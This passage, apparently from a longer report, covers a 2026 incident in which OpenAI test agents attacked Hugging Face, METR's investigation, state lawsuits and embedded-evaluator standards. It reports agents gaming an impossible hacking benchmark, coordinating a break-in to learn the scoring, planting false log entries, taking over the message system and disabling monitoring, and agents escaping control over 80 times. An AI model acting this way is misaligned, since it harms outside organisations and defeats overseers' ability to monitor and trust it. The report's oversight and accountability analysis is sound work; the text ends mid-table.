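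The day before agreeing terms with OpenAI, METR had published its views on how to investigate such an incident. The access it thought a thorough investigation would need, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was greater than what the team got:

| Access needed for a thorough investigation | Access in the Hugging Face investigation |
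|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of the agents' message board activity |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

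OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted the research model after the attack, and that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the team could not test whether the model would repeat the attack.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what instructions the agents had received, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI proposed the question of whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the incident. The questions did not cover the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, so the team could explain much of what the agents did but could not judge whether OpenAI had been careless.

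OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the break-in. This could have made the attack seem like a larger part of the agents' activity than it was. After the team pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, some of them already in the first set. The team then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Other reviewers could use the same method to check whether a lab has given them a fair selection.

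Agents had also planted false entries in about 7% of the transcripts while experimenting with ways to disguise cheating. The false entries that the team found were all small and easy to spot. But by 19 July agents had gained control of the system that held the messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had significantly altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

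The team found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. In the invented example, ten impossible tasks made a model's score misleading. In this incident, agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led to the attack.

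METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers. The difference matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers more securely will not stop an agent that is looking for a way to fool the scoring system. METR and OpenAI agree that the agents misunderstood the scoring. The agents already had answers that would have passed, so they gained nothing from the attack.

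The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of output, which the team could only partly check. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the reasoning of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

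GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it could detect such lying. A second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have objected to a rival's system processing its confidential data.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the investigation's scope and terms. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and the team paraphrased some of the others. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

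METR also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI. It admitted that some of its drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that labs might stop inviting outsiders to investigate incidents. It stood by its conclusions, but readers can't tell how much sharper the report would have been without that worry.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the result "not exactly a complete study". It quoted Greenblatt's own description of the AI analysis as often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A commenter on the LessWrong posting of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter suggested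 that if labs refused, legislators should consider making such investigations compulsory for severe incidents.

The criticism of the terms is fair, but the report came out only six weeks after the attack, with some of its early gaps already filled. A later compulsory investigation could cover OpenAI's conduct if the records still existed.

### The demands from state officials

Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told the company to preserve everything relating to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Forkast reported that their letter covered unreleased models, safety policies and testing procedures, and that they warned OpenAI a court could penalise it for losing evidence. The letter did not require OpenAI to hand anything over, but it may have done more to protect the evidence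 than SB 53, California's disclosure law, which does not make labs keep their test logs.

On 24 August, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence, as part of an investigation into OpenAI's oversight and safeguards (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state was asking about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models, not just the attack on Hugging Face.

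California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls the case the first by a state specifically over these cyberattacks.

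The state makes two claims, both under laws much older than SB 53. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a large number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also covers earlier incidents, including one in June in which OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites.

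Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 such cases as one violation each by the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would come to

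80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, but the order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter far more to the company than the penalties.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state should be able to demand internal records and question staff under oath, including about matters that METR's investigation left out.

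Some of the evidence in the state's complaint comes from OpenAI itself, which reported the 80 cases and disclosed in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta has good reason to use this evidence, but other labs may conclude it is safer not to look for incidents or write them down. A legal duty to record and report incidents would weaken that incentive, because staying silent would also be risky.

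California and Delaware already had some influence over OpenAI's safety decisions through agreements they reached with the company when it restructured in 2025. Under these agreements, a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board oversees the company's model development and can halt a release. Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the agents. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the group found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

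In September, Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general also wrote to Congress, calling for immediate regulation of large AI models and their developers. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September about the Hugging Face attack and similar risks across the industry.

### New rules for high-risk tests

OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors to run on all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Serious alerts go straight to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says it is also clarifying who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which might have helped after the July outage.

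On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of testing by outsiders. It was to cover how the company and its testers agree on the scope of a test, when a tester can use the internet or remove safeguards, what should make a test stop, and how each side notifies the other of an incident. The announcement did not set a deadline for notification. A deadline of about 24 hours, as SB 53 sets for the most urgent incidents, would be reasonable for telling the lab and any victims, since an early warning does not need a full explanation.

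After the German wiki episode, OpenAI published a framework on 16 September for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Mint, citing Reuters, says the company promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If OpenAI had applied that rule in May, it would have had to consider disclosing the message board before anyone understood its importance. But the company still decides what to disclose, and it can easily change the framework because it is voluntary.

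Anthropic promised to monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its contractors more rigorously. It now thinks test environments need the same security as the other systems its models run in. Irregular paused the affected tests, added safeguards and began writing guidance on containing models during hacking evaluations. UK AISI ended the tests involved in its incident and said it was taking further action.

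Most of these changes rely on monitoring, which has weaknesses. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier that month, METR had argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. In practice, that probably means copying every log, as the test runs, to a place the agents cannot reach.

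## The White House Accord and the assessors placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies, study models still in training, and talk to some of the people who build them. Both had promised this in September, after that summer's testing incidents, and both then signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for outside review. No American law sets the terms for these assessors. Each company negotiated its own, and METR appears to have much more freedom at Anthropic than any assessor has at OpenAI.

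### Two pledges and an accord

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to put independent evaluators inside the labs, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic committed to that step whatever its competitors did. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match the commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access".

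Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Outside testers would probably not have learned that the lab in the invented example had dropped ten hacking tasks. Someone working inside the lab might see the discarded runs in the logs or hear about them from the researcher who discarded them.

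On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four layers. Each company keeps internal controls over its AI systems, and an internal team checks those controls. "An independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the company's safety practices, and a board committee provides oversight. The companies also promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions and values, NPR reported.

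An internal team with the power to stop a test might have prevented the Hugging Face attack if staff had passed on the early warnings. An outside auditor who visited once a year probably would not have. OpenAI already had a board committee on safety, which did not prevent the attack.

The Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or evaluator. Because it uses the word "or", a company could presumably satisfy it with either an audit of its conduct or a test of its models, whichever it preferred.

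The Accord also sets no test standards, and they would be hard to write. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative about how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies evaluations, said the problem grows as testers move from a single model to groups of agents, because each step adds new sources of variation.

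The Accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies, although President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. A company that ignored its promises might still face legal action under other laws. California is suing OpenAI partly for allegedly misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and a state could try a similar claim against a company that advertised an outside audit it never arranged. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also opened an industry-wide investigation of AI labs, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

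### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

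Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's design) remain off limits. Architecture is the category most likely to matter for a risk assessment. A design change might, for example, make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it was doing. Anthropic worries about leaks because an evaluator may also work for its competitors, and a month later METR agreed to assess OpenAI's models. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share details of the architecture, after internal approval, when a question requires them, but METR would have to know about a design change before it could ask for the details.

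Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the withheld information. Anthropic had more power over METR's October review and November assessment, which METR had agreed to earlier.

Suppose METR concludes that a new model is more dangerous than Anthropic says, and Anthropic removes two pages of supporting evidence. METR could tell readers that the missing pages mattered and that it believes the redaction went beyond the agreed categories. Readers would know about the disagreement but could not judge who was right, and the arrangement does not appear to include anyone who could settle it. Still, a company that expects a public complaint has a reason to redact less.

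In return, the team has accepted binding agreements and works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues to check the team's reasoning before it publishes.

These terms followed a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said the basic difficulty is that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and important evidence about a model's risks.

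The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms for working with developers. It wants them to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. METR says its report on Anthropic will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". Anthropic's arrangement seems to meet most of these requests. But encouraging staff to talk to METR does not guarantee them a private interview, and an employee with a complaint may care most about keeping it from her manager.

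### Three tiers and four requirements

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. The third and highest tier, which so far includes only METR, has similar publication rights but adds employee-like access.

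SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. Starting with a small project is a sensible way to build trust with a group that will handle dangerous information. It also gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy Anthropic, which decides whether the review is published and whether SecureBio moves up a tier.

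Clubic describes four requirements that Anthropic has set for its evaluators. Evaluators need deep expertise, including an understanding of how a model could distort a test by pretending to be aligned. They should be independent, which means holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Their access should extend to training and safeguards. They should also be free to publish, but Anthropic can stop first-tier evaluators from doing so.

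Accenture is a poor fit for the independence requirement. Tom's Guide reports that the consulting firm was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for that work directly. The companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The fees alone may hardly matter to a firm of Accenture's size, but its staff could have to criticise an important business partner.

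A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Accenture would probably not meet that standard. Reuters describes the Faculty partnership as one of several at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR has, so Anthropic may still be deciding how much to rely on it.

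METR takes no payment, and Anthropic has also discussed pilots with other nonprofits that would use their own funding. These groups would not depend on Anthropic's fees, but only those with generous donors could afford to take part.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reproduces much of the announcement and of Apollo's account of the terms of its agreement. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, when the public has no other way to learn about them.

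Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, which OpenAI calls "subversion". Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not draw it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

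The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. Suppose a model attempts subversion three times and OpenAI's monitors have an independent chance *d* of catching each attempt. The chance that they miss all three is

(1 − *d*)³

If *d* is 90%, this is 0.1%, so a clean record is good evidence that the model made no such attempts, but it is much weaker evidence if *d* is 50%, when the figure rises to 12.5%. The attempts also might not be independent, because a model that found one way around the monitors could use it every time. Apollo therefore needs to know how good the monitors are before it can interpret a lack of alerts.

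For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models, including unreleased ones, and checkpoints (versions saved during training). Apollo will also get relevant training data, test results, records of how staff intervened in training, and behaviour that the monitors flagged, along with the tools and computing power to run its own tests. But Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property.

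METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR will see checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and OpenAI's monitoring records for that run. It can choose its own priorities and experiments within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would examine the monitors.

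OpenAI says in a footnote to its announcement that the alignment assessment will be less expansive than the one METR proposed in October. METR wanted its researchers "ideally" to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code. If METR can examine only one training run, the largest is probably the best choice, because it may produce the most capable model. But METR could miss a problem that arises in a smaller run with different rewards.

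Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and look for gaps or possible improvements, according to ITPro. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire would be a weak independent check on safeguards it had helped OpenAI build. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover approach from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which at least suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

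### What employees tell an assessor

OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can speak to. If someone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. An employee would still have trouble raising a problem quietly.

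An invented case shows how easily a list of approved contacts could miss something. Suppose OpenAI has 200 researchers, five of whom know that a team dropped ten tasks from a test. OpenAI approves 20 people as contacts. If it picks them at random, the chance that at least one of the five is among them is

1 − C(180, 5) / C(200, 5)

or about 41%. OpenAI would presumably pick the people closest to the work, which could raise the chance considerably. It could also lower it, if the company left out the critics or if the five worked in another department.

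Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. To report the dropped tasks, Apollo would need to find the missing runs in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm that they existed. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not repeat what the employee had said.

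A reasonable argument for this rule is that employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and a published report could make office gossip look like a finding. It also gives assessors a reason to look for documents, which other reviewers can check later. But the rule works worst when nobody wrote anything down or somebody deleted the record, because staff may then be the only source, and OpenAI decides whether to confirm what they say.

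Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Each will describe its methods and limitations, including questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Readers will depend heavily on these explanations, because a company can usually find some confidential detail in an unwelcome passage.

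### "Employee-like access" and OpenAI's reply

The public terms suggest large differences between the two companies:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Access | Roughly that of the internal risk assessment teams, except for customer data, privileged information and architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Goodfire: models during training. METR: the largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: approved models and documents |
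| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved contacts; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | Transluce: approved researchers. Goodfire and METR: unclear |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports; statements by employees need attestation or independent proof | Findings published after redaction |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can dispute cuts publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information |
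| Payment | None; labs provide access and tokens | Unclear | METR: none. Goodfire and Transluce: unclear |

Both companies choose their own assessors, and experts told Reuters that this raises concerns about independence. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI might have good reasons to reject someone, such as a recent job at a competitor, but it could also keep out a researcher who had criticised it. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce on the same terms as its earlier testers.

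Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Those messages might show why researchers reran a test or stopped it early, which an assessor may not learn from the results they chose to save. Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees can point out what an outsider has overlooked.

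Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but says that it does not meet the commitment Altman made on 12 September. He notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord without mentioning that commitment. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord. But the Accord asks for much less than Altman promised, so a company that quietly replaced his commitment with the Accord could comply and still give evaluators far less access.

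OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations currently have no standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company says it has a process for confirming information that assessors learn informally.

OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, but Altman had set one, and Anthropic had announced wider access for METR a month earlier. Starting with a narrower programme could still be prudent, because every assessor with a company laptop gives an attacker another way in, and thieves had already stolen one of METR's keys in August. But security cannot explain why OpenAI must be involved before an employee has a serious conversation with Apollo.

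### Six people and a whole lab

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public agency that can order changes, and a bank cannot replace them if it dislikes their findings. METR has no such authority at Anthropic and is there under a voluntary agreement.

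Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents, and wants the number of embedded researchers to grow as the models become more capable.

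Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after the summer incidents. Six people each reading 20 transcripts a day would need 1,175 working days, or about five years, to read that many. In practice the METR team would use AI models to search the transcripts, as METR did at OpenAI, and would face the same problem of checking the models' output.

Six people can still do useful work if they choose a narrow question. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took roughly six person-months. Apollo's pilot would come to 24 person-months if all six members worked full time, and it covers only one kind of misbehaviour. John Strand, who owns another security company, called Anthropic's announcement "the best news I've seen all week" and argued that models going rogue is a business risk for the labs.

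Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. METR now has a team inside Anthropic and two planned assessments at OpenAI, and by October it was investigating the incidents in Anthropic's hacking tests. The rule that separates the Anthropic team from other METR staff may make it harder to move people to the most urgent project. If METR has a blind spot, it could miss the same problem at both companies.

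It is unclear whether the Accord's other signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, have named assessors. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026, and xAI has given METR access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Neither arrangement placed an evaluator inside a company on terms like those at Anthropic. The Accord doesn't require such a placement, so any of the four could meet its pledge with an ordinary outside review.

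### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in early October, about six weeks before it announced its assessors. They said afterwards that they worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators, Boise State Public Radio reported. Two of them link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, but OpenAI denies the connection.

One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote on X that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if the auditors had employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak has an obvious reason to criticize OpenAI, but the public terms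 support his point about access.

According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the dismissals came the same week that David Robinson resigned from OpenAI. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with each major launch. He said the companies were not being nearly careful enough, and that the problem lay in their culture as well as their rules.

A company may have legitimate grounds to dismiss someone who shares confidential information without permission, and the public lacks the evidence to judge what happened here. But employees who believe colleagues were dismissed for speaking frankly with evaluators are likely to be more guarded with the next assessors, whatever the actual reason. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who go to the authorities, but it may not protect someone who takes the same concern to Apollo or METR.

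## Standards for the evaluators themselves

When Anthropic and OpenAI chose assessors to work inside their companies, they did not have to follow any outside definition of a competent or independent evaluator. The White House Accord has no such definition, and California will not require auditors to join its registry until 2029. Evaluators and researchers have therefore started writing standards for their own field. They largely agree on conflicts of interest, but have made less progress on how to tell a good evaluator from a bad one because there is no agreed way to measure most of the dangers.

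### AEF-1 and the conditions for independent work

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations in *AI Evaluator Forum*, its invitation to the network's launch in San Diego. Version 1 of that standard, AEF-1 ("Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations"), dates from December 2025.

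AEF-1 covers the terms on which an evaluator works. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the access needed depends on the question. An evaluator can use the public version to test whether a product refuses hacking requests, but needs a version without safeguards to test whether the model is able to hack. Charnock and colleagues quote this rule in their January 2026 paper on evaluator access and point out that AEF-1 does not say concretely when each kind of access is necessary. A lab and an evaluator could therefore disagree about what access is needed while both claiming to follow AEF-1.

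People should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites AEF-1 for the principles that payment should not depend on the findings and that evaluators should choose their own methods and criteria for success. In the invented example, the lab therefore could not make an evaluator reuse the lab's 40 hacking tasks.

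Evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, has worked at Transluce, and at least two co-authors have worked at METR. Both organisations have since agreed to assess OpenAI. These evaluators know from experience which contract terms get in the way of an honest evaluation, but they also have an interest in rules that suit organisations like theirs. AEF-1 is a recommended baseline for contracts, so a lab can refuse terms it dislikes.

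Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the forum has since endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them. They propose more detailed terms. The developer would have to give assessors any information they requested or share a specific reason for refusing. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control, and the developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive material. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board or another oversight body. These terms are closer to METR's at Anthropic than to Apollo's at OpenAI.

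### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. For example, an auditor might find that a public chatbot is well controlled without looking at an internal model with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how many errors of this kind an audit could have ruled out.

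At AAL-1, or "limited assurance", an auditor usually spends a few weeks testing one system through its programming interface. The auditor can switch off some safeguards and sees a little internal information, but mostly relies on what the company says. In the invented example, an AAL-1 auditor might run new hacking tasks and get 45% where the lab got 30%, but would probably not learn about the ten dropped tasks.

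An AAL-2 audit ("moderate assurance") takes months. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads samples of its logs and decision records, and interviews staff from several departments. The auditor also checks that the model under test is the one the company released. These steps can expose selective reporting. If the hacking test is in the sample, the auditor has a reasonable chance of finding the dropped tasks.

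AAL-3, "high assurance", requires a multi-year engagement in which auditors have full access to all models and the authority to examine any system or decision. They track the company's use of computing power to detect large undisclosed training runs. Someone other than the company must pay the auditors. They would probably find the dropped tasks without a tip from an employee, but a company that had tampered with the monitoring systems might still fool them.

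At AAL-4, "very high assurance", the auditors assume the company may be trying to cheat. They use logs that reveal tampering, inspect hardware and make unannounced visits, and several teams check the results independently. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues draw on the verification of arms control treaties, and think such audits might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

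| Level | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–600,000 per engagement | Already achievable |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more per engagement | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that serious investment begins soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's team at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, because it has broad internal access but cannot examine everything.

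A high level means that the auditor is confident in the conclusion, even if the conclusion is that the company's safeguards are poor. A company could still advertise an "AAL-3 audit" as if the number were a safety rating. The level also depends heavily on access and effort, which can't make up for a test that measures the wrong thing.

### Fees, shares and former employees

Brundage and colleagues say an audit firm should not depend on any one client for a "material" share of its revenue. In other fields, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. They do not set a figure for frontier AI but suggest the limit may need to be higher because there are so few possible clients.

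Simple arithmetic supports them. If an auditor earns equal fees from *n* labs and has no other income, each lab supplies

1/*n*

of its revenue. With five clients, that is 20% each. The auditor would need seven clients to stay below 15% and ten to reach 10%. Income from other work would also help, but a small firm with one $1 million audit would need total fees of about $6.7 million to bring that client down to 15%.

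A strict revenue limit would therefore favour large accounting and consulting firms, which are also the most likely to do other business with the labs. Accenture, for example, could easily pass a revenue test while running a joint business group with Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues want firms to keep auditing separate from consulting, and Kalkar and colleagues would bar verification organisations from selling advice on how to fix the faults they find. Without rules like these, a revenue limit will mostly exclude the specialists.

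Share ownership is also a problem, because many people who understand frontier models have worked at a lab and own part of it. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the audited company, but would let others on the team own shares if they disclosed them. A former employee who had left too recently to lead an audit could work as a subcontractor on a specific technical question.

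AEF-1 is stricter. If a researcher with $2 million of shares in the lab offered to help an auditor read its hacking logs, AEF-1 would require her to step aside, while Brundage and colleagues would let her help if she disclosed the shares. Their exception makes sense for a narrow question whose answer a colleague can check, such as whether a log is complete. It is harder to defend if she decides whether the model's behaviour is dangerous, because her judgement could affect the value of her shares.

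They acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. They leave some cases for later rules, such as when someone owns part of a lab through an index fund or holds shares in a private company that they cannot sell quickly.

None of these rules would reveal that an evaluator is friends with a lab's safety team and shares its views. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology that shared social networks and beliefs about AI risk could produce a "monoculture". They admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones. Using evaluators from several fields would probably help, but this is difficult while so few people can do the work.

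### What more access does to a test result

The January paper by Charnock and colleagues divides access into three levels, which describe what an evaluator can see and do. Assurance levels instead describe how far readers can rely on the evaluator's conclusion.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends requests and reads the output | Minimal | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
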